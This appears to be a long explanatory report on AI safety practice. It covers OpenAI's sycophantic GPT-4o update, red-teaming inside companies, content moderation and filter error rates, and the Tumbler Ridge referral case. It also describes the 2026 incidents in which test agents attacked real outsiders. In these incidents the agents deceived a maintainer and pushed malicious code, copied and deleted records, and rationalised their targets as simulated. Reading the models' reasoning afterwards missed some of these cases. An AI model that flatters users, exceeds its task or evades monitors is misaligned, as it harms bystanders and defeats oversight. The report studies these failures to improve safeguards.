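OpenAI began releasing an update of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of how the release decision went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

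The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought users' ratings had probably increased sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

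Before release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests, including tests of behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, along with sensitive subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk and some were researching related problems.

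Staff experienced in judging models also tried the update by hand. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly warned about sycophancy. Despite these concerns, OpenAI released the update because the users in the trial had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test had a baseline and real users, but it measured whether people liked the answers, which is a poor way to detect whether a model tells people what they like to hear. Validation failed because the favourable evidence, though probably accurate, did not support the claim that the model was fit for people seeking advice. The expert testers had better evidence on that point, but it was not quantified and no rule allowed it to stop a launch.

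By Sunday, OpenAI could see from its monitoring and users' complaints that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because staff wanted to avoid causing new faults. The company could restore it only because it ran the model on its own servers and had kept a working earlier version.

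OpenAI then changed its procedure. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when they are hard to measure and the A/B results are good. It also planned to test for sycophancy, offer volunteers an early trial and give more weight to testing by hand. It said it would announce even small updates, having not announced this one because it expected the effects to be subtle.

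These changes address the right weakness, since under the new rule the testers' unease could have delayed the update. But the account omits who made the decision and how many testers had objected. If qualitative evidence can block a launch, someone also has to judge how much unease is enough, usually a few days before the launch date the rest of the company expects.

### What red-teamers describe inside companies

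Bixuan Ren, EunJeong Cheon and Jianghui Li studied that pressure from the testers' side in *Organization Matters*. They interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. Ten worked at technology companies, five were university researchers and two worked on government projects. Two of the ten worked for firms that tested other companies' systems. Only two of the 17 were women, the average age was 26, and more than half had been red-teaming for less than a year.

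The three researchers identify "organizational resistance", "organizational mediocracy" and "organizational inertia" as forces that weaken red-teaming.

Red teams meet resistance when their findings threaten a nearly finished product. Eleven participants described red-teaming that began only after the software was built, and four said it sometimes began just before release. One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. Another found a serious flaw in weather-prediction software, which the defenders could not repair because it was part of the system's basic design. Managers had at first been amused by some of the team's results and considered using them in advertising, but they ordered the team to stop once they understood the flaw.

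The researchers use "mediocracy" to mean settling for the minimum that regulators demand. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and checked whether the chatbot would reproduce them. A social media company divided a similar list among four people, who discussed only their assigned words. An engineer at an online retailer said her company did not want to be the worst in its industry on AI safety, but "we'll aim to be the second least" compliant, because regulators would notice only the worst.

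Inertia comes from familiarity, because red-teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults where that knowledge leads them and can miss others. A company can also miss faults if it consults subject experts instead of users. Psychologists advised one company on a therapy chatbot, but standard questionnaires that worked in a clinic confused or annoyed people when a chatbot presented them, so the company had to shorten them.

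These problems are worse when the red team has little standing. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Most companies offered no psychological support to people who looked at disturbing material. One participant said managers gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to resign.

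The interviews cannot show how common any of this is. The researchers found participants through social networks and asked them to suggest others, so the group may include many people with similar experiences or complaints. They did not check each tester's story with the managers involved. Most participants were young and new to the work, and many tested narrow products such as shopping tools, under Chinese content rules, which differ greatly from those in Europe or America. An experienced red team at a large developer might have far more influence.

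Even so, the study helps explain how a formally sound process can fail. If a manager has already told the testers to stop, a decision-maker may approve a release in good faith based on a safety case that lacks its most important evidence. The researchers propose involving users and starting red-teaming earlier, before repairs become expensive. Companies could also let testers send serious findings directly to whoever approves the release. That would have helped the weather-software team only if the approving executive was not one of those who wanted the tests to end.

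### David Robinson's resignation

A more senior person, David Robinson, explained in *The Atlantic* in October 2026 why he had resigned from OpenAI. He had spent three and a half years at the company and led work on the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

Robinson wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", but that this was becoming too dangerous as models grew more capable. He pointed to the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he praised his former colleagues' intelligence and effort and blamed the rush from one launch to the next for a lack of care. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power stations, where slow planning and several layers of protection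 keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was ensuring its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Most of this reply concerns technical controls, whereas Robinson's complaint was mainly about pace. Better monitoring could catch more faults, but staff would still need time to investigate them before a launch.

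Robinson saw closely, through his work, how OpenAI turned test results into public claims, so his criticism deserves more weight than an outsider's. But it is one person's judgement, and it does not establish that OpenAI should have stopped any of the 12 launches. In the same week, however, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests, so a bad result could still stop a release when the tests measured the problem.

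## Content moderation after release

Before release, testers can try only a sample of the requests a product will receive. Afterwards, millions of people send it requests that nobody tested, and the developer and deployer have to deal with the harmful ones as they arrive. Social media companies do similar work on published posts, but chatbot moderators deal mostly with private conversations in which their own company's product generated half the text.

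### The path of one request

Suppose a customer asks the household-goods shop's chatbot to write a threatening letter to a neighbour. The AI company's usage policy already forbids threats, and the shop accepted that policy when it bought access. The shop may also have added narrower rules, such as limiting the chatbot to orders and returns. At Anthropic, the Safeguards team writes the usage policy, helps shape the model's training, runs the filters and investigates misuse, according to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

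The customer's message goes both to the model and through automated filters. Anthropic's filters are versions of Claude that the company has instructed or trained to detect particular violations, and several can run at once while the conversation continues. To detect known images of child sexual abuse, the company computes a code from each uploaded image and compares it with the codes of those images.

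The model itself may refuse a request. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that the company trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions or planning help that could meaningfully enable violence, but to answer neutral questions about history or the news. If a filter detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malicious software, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's reply. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic stops the reply altogether.

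People then review some of what the filters flag. OpenAI's reviewers read the surrounding conversation and look for patterns over time, because a threatening sentence may come from a novel or a bad joke. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for a fuller investigation. Anthropic's reviewers also check the filters and decide borderline cases, according to its *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*.

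Some misuse is visible only across many messages. One flattering comment about a politician is harmless, but an account that produces thousands of them under different names may be running a propaganda campaign. Anthropic therefore has software summarise individual interactions and then examine all the summaries for an account together.

If reviewers confirm a violation, the company can warn the user or close the account. OpenAI also bans the person's other accounts, tries to stop them opening new ones and allows appeals. It may also report the user to an outside body. Most of these reports concern child abuse. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports between January and June 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such cases.

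| Step | AI company (developer) | Shop (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Sets rules for all its customers | Accepts those rules and adds its own |
| Refusal | Trains the model to decline harmful requests | Tells the chatbot which subjects to avoid |
| Filters | Runs them on its own servers | Can add filters suited to its product |
| Human review | Examines flags from many products | Examines complaints, with knowledge of the customer |
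| Account action | Can cut off the shop | Can cut off the customer |
| Referral | Reports what its reviewers find | Reports what its own staff find |

OpenAI does the work in both columns when it runs ChatGPT. When the shop buys access, the AI company may see only requests from the shop's account and be unable to tell its customers apart. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* guidance therefore advises deployers to store an identifier for each request and consider assigning one to each user. Without these identifiers, the shop could struggle to find the customer who wanted the threatening letter, and it could lose access if the violations continued.

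Developers also give deployers some ready-made tools. OpenAI publishes sample policies for protecting teenagers, which deployers can adapt and combine with their own safeguards, but it warns that these policies don't reflect the full extent of its internal rules. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes a tool for detecting child abuse material and guidance for other developers, both of which the company added in November 2026.

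### What filters catch, block and cost

Every filter misses some harmful messages, blocks some harmless ones and uses computing power. Anthropic published figures for all three in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper about filters aimed mainly at CBRN misuse. In an automated test with 10,000 adversarial requests, 86 per cent succeeded against Claude without the filters and 4.4 per cent with them. In a sample of ordinary traffic, the filters raised the share of requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. They also increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

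The computing power that filters use matters because they have to run all the time. An Anthropic recruitment post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, describes filters that run over every conversation with the company's Opus models. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a design in which a light check screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a heavier filter. Together with other changes, this used a fortieth of the computing power needed to run a heavy filter on every exchange, and it refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic.

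A refusal rate of 0.05 per cent still means 500 refusals per million requests. The 4.4 per cent figure has the usual weaknesses of an attack success rate, and the developer measured all these figures itself. But they are much more useful than a claim that a filter is "highly accurate", because they let a deployer see the trade-offs.

Harmful messages are also rare, and this makes even a good filter wrong most of the time. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 1 message in 100,000 is harmful. A filter catches 95 per cent of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. The share of its flags that are right is:

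correct share = (harmful share × share caught) ÷ (harmful share × share caught + harmless share × share wrongly flagged)

A filter might catch 95 of the 100 harmful messages in a set of 10 million, but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Only 95 of its roughly 10,095 flags, or about 1 per cent, would be correct. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem because the share of correct flags depends on how common harmful messages are.

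Catching more of the harmful messages barely increases the share of flags that are correct. A filter that caught all 100 harmful messages would still be right in only about 1 per cent of its flags, whereas one that made a tenth as many false alarms would be right in about 9 per cent. If a second check examined every flagged message, again catching 95 per cent of the harmful ones and clearing 99 per cent of the harmless ones, about 90 harmful and 100 harmless messages would remain flagged. Nearly half the flags would then be right, but the system would miss five more harmful messages. Real filters do less well in combination because they tend to make mistakes on the same messages.

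A single accuracy figure, such as the 96 per cent that Anthropic reported for its nuclear classifier, doesn't show how many of the errors are missed harm and how many are false alarms.

The action after a flag should therefore depend on how likely the flag is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do. Giving the model an extra instruction does little harm if the user is innocent. If a company closed every flagged account in the illustration, it would ban about a hundred innocent people for each guilty one. Human review prevents this but is slow. At two minutes a flag, one person would need about 336 hours to read the first filter's output.

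### How tests and filters improve each other

Red-team findings reach the filters through the usage policy. Anthropic asks outside experts in subjects such as terrorism, child safety and mental health to test its policies with difficult requests, then uses the results to change the policies, the model's training and the filters. Its CBRN filters start from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A model generates many examples of each, and engineers train the filters on them. If a red team finds a gap, staff can revise the list and generate new examples. The permitted examples matter as much as the forbidden ones, because a filter trained only on dangerous chemistry might block a student's homework.

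A finding can also change the product. Anthropic's tests of a tool that lets Claude operate a computer showed that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. Before launching it, the company built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

After release, investigators look for misuse that the filters missed. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, its investigators first detect suspicious activity, then work out what the person was doing and how, identify who was responsible if the evidence allows, ban the accounts and strengthen the defences. Their leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources.

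A case from February 2026 shows why refusals alone are not enough. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same user had asked it to edit status reports about a wider set of covert operations, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). Editing a report looks like ordinary office work, so a filter that judged the request by itself might well have allowed it. The reports gave investigators evidence of what OpenAI called a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent.

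OpenAI banned those accounts, along with others belonging to romance scammers and to people posing as law firms and US officials. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that several of these users had combined ChatGPT with other tools and social media accounts, so the bans took away only one of their tools.

Staff can turn each case into new test requests for the next model. The shop can do the same on a small scale. Whenever a customer reports a bad answer, it can add the question that led to it to its 400 questions. Neither will learn from misuse that nobody notices, so developers still need red-teamers to look for problems that haven't happened yet.

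### The account banned before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five children and a staff member at the local secondary school before killing herself (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that she also injured about 25 people. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

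The first steps of the moderation chain had worked. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that an automated system detected the account and human reviewers then examined it. The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the user's messages had described gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it to the police.

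*Tumbler Ridge school shooter ChatGPT account banned*, by SeekYourSounds, quotes OpenAI's threshold for a referral as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company judged that the conversations did not meet this threshold. It also said that reporting too readily can cause distress, for example when police arrive at a user's home.

The base-rate problem explains why a company can't send every flag to the police, but it is a weaker defence here because people had already read the conversations and judged them serious enough for a ban. The threshold for reporting was the bigger problem. Requiring imminent harm catches a user who names a target and a date, but it can miss someone who plans an attack without telling the chatbot either.

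The ban also left OpenAI unable to monitor that account, while the danger remained. The user opened a second account, which the company's system for catching repeat offenders missed. OpenAI found it only after the police had named her, and then gave the police its details. The company was also slow to contact the right people. The provincial government said OpenAI's staff met its officials the day after the shooting, at a meeting arranged beforehand, and didn't mention the account. The staff asked for a police contact the following day.

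O'Leary wrote in the letter that, some months earlier, OpenAI had begun to consult mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases and had stopped expecting users to reveal the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the revised criteria, she wrote, the company would have referred the account to the police. OpenAI also promised a direct contact with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the level at which its automated systems flag violence.

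In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". He had already asked for a national threshold for when AI companies must report a user. A coroner's inquest will examine the part AI played, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

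The courts will have to decide whether OpenAI's own threshold was adequate. Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits in April, and 30 more followed in September. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports that the province sued separately, asserting that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the shooting. The plaintiffs also say that the safety team recommended telling the police and that executives chose only to close the account. OpenAI denies that the executives named in the claim were involved. Jung (정, 2026), a South Korean lawyer, points out in a newspaper column that nobody has yet proved who made the decision, how specific the conversations were or whether a report would have stopped the attack.

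Jung also identifies an incentive not to look for dangerous conversations. A company that searches for them may face more liability than one that doesn't, because it can no longer plead ignorance. A legal threshold like the one Eby wants could help companies decide what to do when they find something, but it would be hard to set. If it were too low, the police would receive many reports about novelists and angry teenagers who pose no danger.

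### Two hundred referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country or type of threat and no count of arrests. To judge whether the new criteria are better than the old ones, outsiders would also need to know how many cases reviewers considered, how many referrals the police found credible and how many users became violent after OpenAI chose not to refer them.

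In one case that OpenAI cited as a success, the company told the FBI about a farmer in Brazil who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. The FBI passed the information to the Brazilian government, and the man spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag. He denies guilt, and his lawyer says that OpenAI handed over what he typed without ChatGPT's replies. If so, it could have been hard for investigators to tell a plan from a fantasy that the chatbot had encouraged.

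In October OpenAI announced measures that stop short of calling the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). ChatGPT will also give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and withhold practical information about weapons from teenagers, even if they show no violent intent. The rule for teenagers will block many innocent questions, but each mistake does little harm. OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to particular figures.

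### When the weights are public

Nearly every step in this chain depends on the model running on a company's servers. When someone downloads the weights and runs a private copy, the only protection left is what the developer trained into the model.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to strengthen that protection in October 2026. Before releasing the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33 per cent.

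The removal reduced the score's rise between models from 57.5 points to 48. Anyone who downloads the new model still gets a much better hacking tool than the old one, even though Moonshot deliberately weakened it.

One reason may be that Moonshot acted late in the process. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the new model shares its base with Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If Moonshot removed material only at that stage, the base would have kept whatever it had already learned about hacking. General programming skill also carries over to hacking, so no developer could remove all hacking ability without making the model worse at ordinary work.

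TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that government testers found Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes a warning that the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Moderation at one company might affect another company's open model. A US official has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests that, if this is true, Anthropic's filters could help explain why Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than at other tasks, since they would have kept advanced attacks out of the copied answers. Other explanations are possible, and any such protection would probably not last long, given that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored much higher.

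When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, it promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Publishing them lets outsiders check the company's figures, but also lets them train the model further on the kind of material Moonshot removed. A more useful test of removing this material would measure how much time and money it takes to restore the ability the model lost.

### The people who read harmful material

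Filters and refusals both depend on people who read disturbing text and decide what counts as harmful. In 2023 *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya had labelled passages about subjects such as child abuse, murder and torture so that OpenAI could build a filter. They took home less than $2 an hour, and some described lasting distress. There is older and more extensive evidence of such harm from social media, where Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to American moderators, some of whom had developed post-traumatic stress disorder.

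*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) warns that AI companies could repeat this history. Red-teamers look for much the same things as social media moderators, including graphic violence, hate speech, child abuse and self-harm. Companies again began with their own employees and then moved some of the work to contractors, often abroad. Employees have more job security, but they may be unable to refuse an assignment, and confidentiality agreements can stop them from discussing it publicly. Workers hired through several layers of contractors are harder to trace and protect. The four researchers work at Microsoft, and their essay draws on earlier studies of similar work rather than a new survey of red-teamers.

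Red-teaming may also cause a strain that moderation doesn't, because a red-teamer may spend the day imagining what an abuser would ask for and then asking for it, rather than reading what somebody else wrote. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should treat this strain as a workplace safety issue. It draws on protections from other professions with similar demands, including therapy, conflict photography and acting, where performers have routines for stepping out of a role. Nobody has good figures on how many red-teamers suffer harm. They are worth collecting, because most companies in Ren, Cheon and Li's interviews in China offered no psychological support.

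Some protections for moderators are simple. Facebook's settlement included counselling and viewing tools that mute sound and show videos in black and white. Employers can also rotate staff, limit their hours on the worst material and let them decline a subject without damaging their careers. A contract with an outside firm can require the same protections, although this will make the work more expensive.

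Better filters won't remove the need for these measures. In the invented example, reviewers who relied on one filter would read about 10,000 harmless messages and 95 harmful ones. With the second check, they would read only about 190 messages, but 90 of those would be harmful. Reviewers would spend far less time reading but see almost as much harmful material, with far fewer harmless messages in between. An employer that limited only total working hours would miss this change.

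## How incidents are handled and reported

When a failure is too serious for a moderator to resolve by blocking a message or closing an account, the organisation has to stop the harm, find the cause and tell the people affected. It often has to start before it understands what happened. Computer security teams have a well-practised routine for this, which AI developers have largely borrowed. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute had to use it for an incident in one of its own tests.

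### From the first alert to the public report

Suppose the household-goods shop's chatbot has told thirty customers that a recalled electric heater is safe. The shop detects the problem when one of them complains and the employee who answers complaints recognises the heater. The employee tells the manager, who triages the problem, which means deciding how serious it is and who should deal with it. Because the heater could start a house fire, the manager puts the problem ahead of everything else that day. To contain the harm, the manager switches the chatbot off and has staff answer questions instead.

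Next, the manager notifies the thirty customers, the AI company and any product-safety authority that has to be told. The person who set up the chatbot then checks the shop's product records, while the AI company examines the model. Whoever is responsible for the faulty part repairs it. The shop may never publish an account of the incident, but a large developer should, because other companies may have the same fault.

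A large organisation divides this work among more people. Security staff usually detect the problem, and an incident lead handles triage and can order a shutdown. Lawyers and communications staff notify outsiders, engineers and researchers investigate, and senior managers approve what the organisation publishes. The stages overlap because customers need to be warned about a dangerous heater before investigators know why the chatbot recommended it.

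The cause of an AI incident is usually less clear than that of an ordinary security breach, where investigators can often establish that an intruder used a stolen password, cancel the password and count the records taken. If a shop's AI assistant gives customers a wrong answer about a heater, the error could have come from an old product record, the shop's instructions, a recent model update or the way customers worded the question. The same question may get a correct answer the next day.

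The fault may also have no simple patch, because a model has no single line of code that programmers can correct to stop it recommending heaters. The developer can add a filter, retrain the model or restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025, but any of these changes can introduce new faults. If the fault is in the model, every deployer that uses it has the same problem. The developer can warn them all but doesn't know which of them sell heaters.

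### Ten runs out of 122

The institute's incident began during a comparison of two simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents based on seven models made 122 runs in total, trying to find a protected piece of data. The institute had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had also left the agents connected to the internet, partly so they could download tools.

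On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers from a test system. The team running the evaluation began checking the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real, public software project. The institute declared an incident, stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines.

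That was a fast response to the alert, but the agents had begun acting against outsiders on 25 July, and nobody at the institute knew for about three days.

Investigators eventually counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the software project's maintainer into accepting its code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also tried to get other people, or their AI coding assistants, to run harmful programs. The institute found no resulting real-world harm.

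The behaviour occurred in 8 per cent of runs overall, but the rate differed widely between models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to the company's Mythos 5 model, a rate of 21 per cent across that model's 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the tenth, out of 35 runs. The other five models showed none of this behaviour in their 44 runs combined.

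Even 21 per cent is not a reliable failure rate, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing what it had set up. Later agents found and used them, so one agent's misconduct may have made misconduct in later runs more likely.

The institute notified GitHub, which hosted the software project, before going public. The two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and to inform the users the agents had approached. The institute also contacted other affected parties. It published its account on 4 August, one week after the alert.

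By then the institute was also looking for older cases. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute had scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations, containing nearly four million messages. In AI incidents, agents often produce far more text than staff can read, so investigators depend on automated searches that can miss things.

### Which roles worked and which were missing

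The security team noticed the problem, the evaluation team understood the agents' activity well enough to recognise it as an attack, and somebody had the authority to stop the tests at once. Two people outside the institute also limited the damage. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who grew suspicious of a program opened it only in an isolated environment. The institute concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

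Nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran. The alert came from general security monitoring, which detected the transfers only after they had happened. Monitoring designed for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the agents earlier.

Someone also needed to be responsible for the decision to allow internet access. The institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. No one caught a mistake in the task instructions that, in some runs, led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The mistake explains only part of the behaviour, because some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

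Finally, the institute hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It had assumed that models with safety training did not need telling.

The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised three changes before resuming them:

- It would control internet access tightly, and staff would have to justify allowing it rather than grant it by default.
- It would monitor evaluations as they ran, so that it could flag or block actions outside the task.
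- It would redesign evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and check that each task could be solved in the intended way.

On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three changes, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most testing. The interruption had lasted about nine weeks. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that by the start of December AISI was publishing results from its hardest simulated network yet.

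Australia's cyber security agency drew similar conclusions in *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026. The guidance advises organisations to write a threat model for the test itself, give agents credentials that staff can quickly revoke, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on instructions or a model's own safeguards. The institute's later experiments support that warning, because telling Mythos 5 not to attack did not always stop it.

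### The companies' incidents that summer

On 21 July, a week before the institute's alert, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had entered outsiders' systems during hacking tests. The institute had connected its agents to the internet on purpose. In Anthropic's tests, the instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The same outside partner had built all the tests involved.

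The damage was also more serious. In one case, Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped after identifying them as real.

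Anthropic found these three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and discovered them only in August while collecting records for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first scan flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as serious. An AI model did nearly all the reading, so the search could have missed serious incidents that Claude did not recognise.

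Anthropic resumed its own testing by the start of September under new security rules (Kobie, 2026, *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*). Outside partners must meet certain requirements before they run an unreleased model without its safeguards against hacking. The company also gave METR eight weeks to investigate, with an option to extend, and permission to interview staff about confidential matters. METR and Redwood Research had spent only six days at OpenAI.

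*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) lists a later case at Meta that involved an outside company's hacking test, another at Google in which a model gained unauthorised access to three external systems, and two further OpenAI incidents from September. A single careless team is unlikely to explain incidents at so many organisations within a few months.

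### Why the agents did it

In this case, investigators had to look for a technical weakness, as they would in an ordinary breach, and also explain why a model with safety training had attacked strangers. Their main evidence was the reasoning that models write as they work, which does not always accurately reflect what caused their actions.

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that the systems they were attacking were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, saying that the models' reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated despite considerable evidence against this. It also said it regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The institute had been more careful in August, reporting that it could not yet tell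 what the agents had understood.

The two organisations published separate analyses of the institute's incident on 23 October. The institute's researchers recreated the situation in a simulation cut off from the outside world. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to make it clearer that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They made as many as 16 such edits, then let the agent continue.

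With all 16 edits, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every run, but when the researchers asked it directly, it usually replied that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task. They then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Most of the other models tested showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions, though the gap partly depended on how the researchers worded the question.

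Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such tools. None of its clearly invalid arguments supported treating the maintainer as real, and Järviniemi and colleagues call this pattern "motivated reasoning".

Anthropic's September analysis had found a similar bias in the company's own incidents, so Anthropic and the institute broadly agree about Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) points out that they differ over why Anthropic's newer models behave better. Anthropic puts more weight on improved training, while the institute suspects that the newer models may simply be better at recognising a test.

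The institute tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic based its replication on one of its own incidents and counted severely harmful actions of any kind.

| Model | Institute's scenarios | Anthropic's replication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | About 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | About 30% |
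| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | About 30% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not reported |

Both tests show a large improvement after Mythos 5, but they differ so much on Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 that neither can predict how often those models would misbehave in a real network. The rates for OpenAI's models rose from one model to the next, but GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of its runs the model correctly wrote that the results it was receiving were fabricated.

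Anthropic has some direct evidence for its explanation. When it added more safety exercises to a model's training, the model showed less biased reasoning on a separate test. The institute lacks the training information it would need to check this. Its own evidence is that Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a safety test in only 2 per cent of runs, while Anthropic's later models did so much more often. Both explanations could be partly right. But each predicts lower rates in tests that models can recognise, so the lower rates alone aren't enough to tell the two apart, and the institute's caution seems justified.

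The two analyses are also not fully independent, because the researchers shared findings with each other and the institute used Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, to run its simulations and classify the results. METR is reviewing the transcripts separately.

Anthropic could not find a single root cause in its training data, so it has nothing specific to remove and has to rely on several layers of protection. It tested some of these against the original records. New monitors that can block an agent as it works reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A different monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning described the targets as simulated. An organisation that relied on such a monitor could miss the incidents in which a model's reasoning was most misleading.

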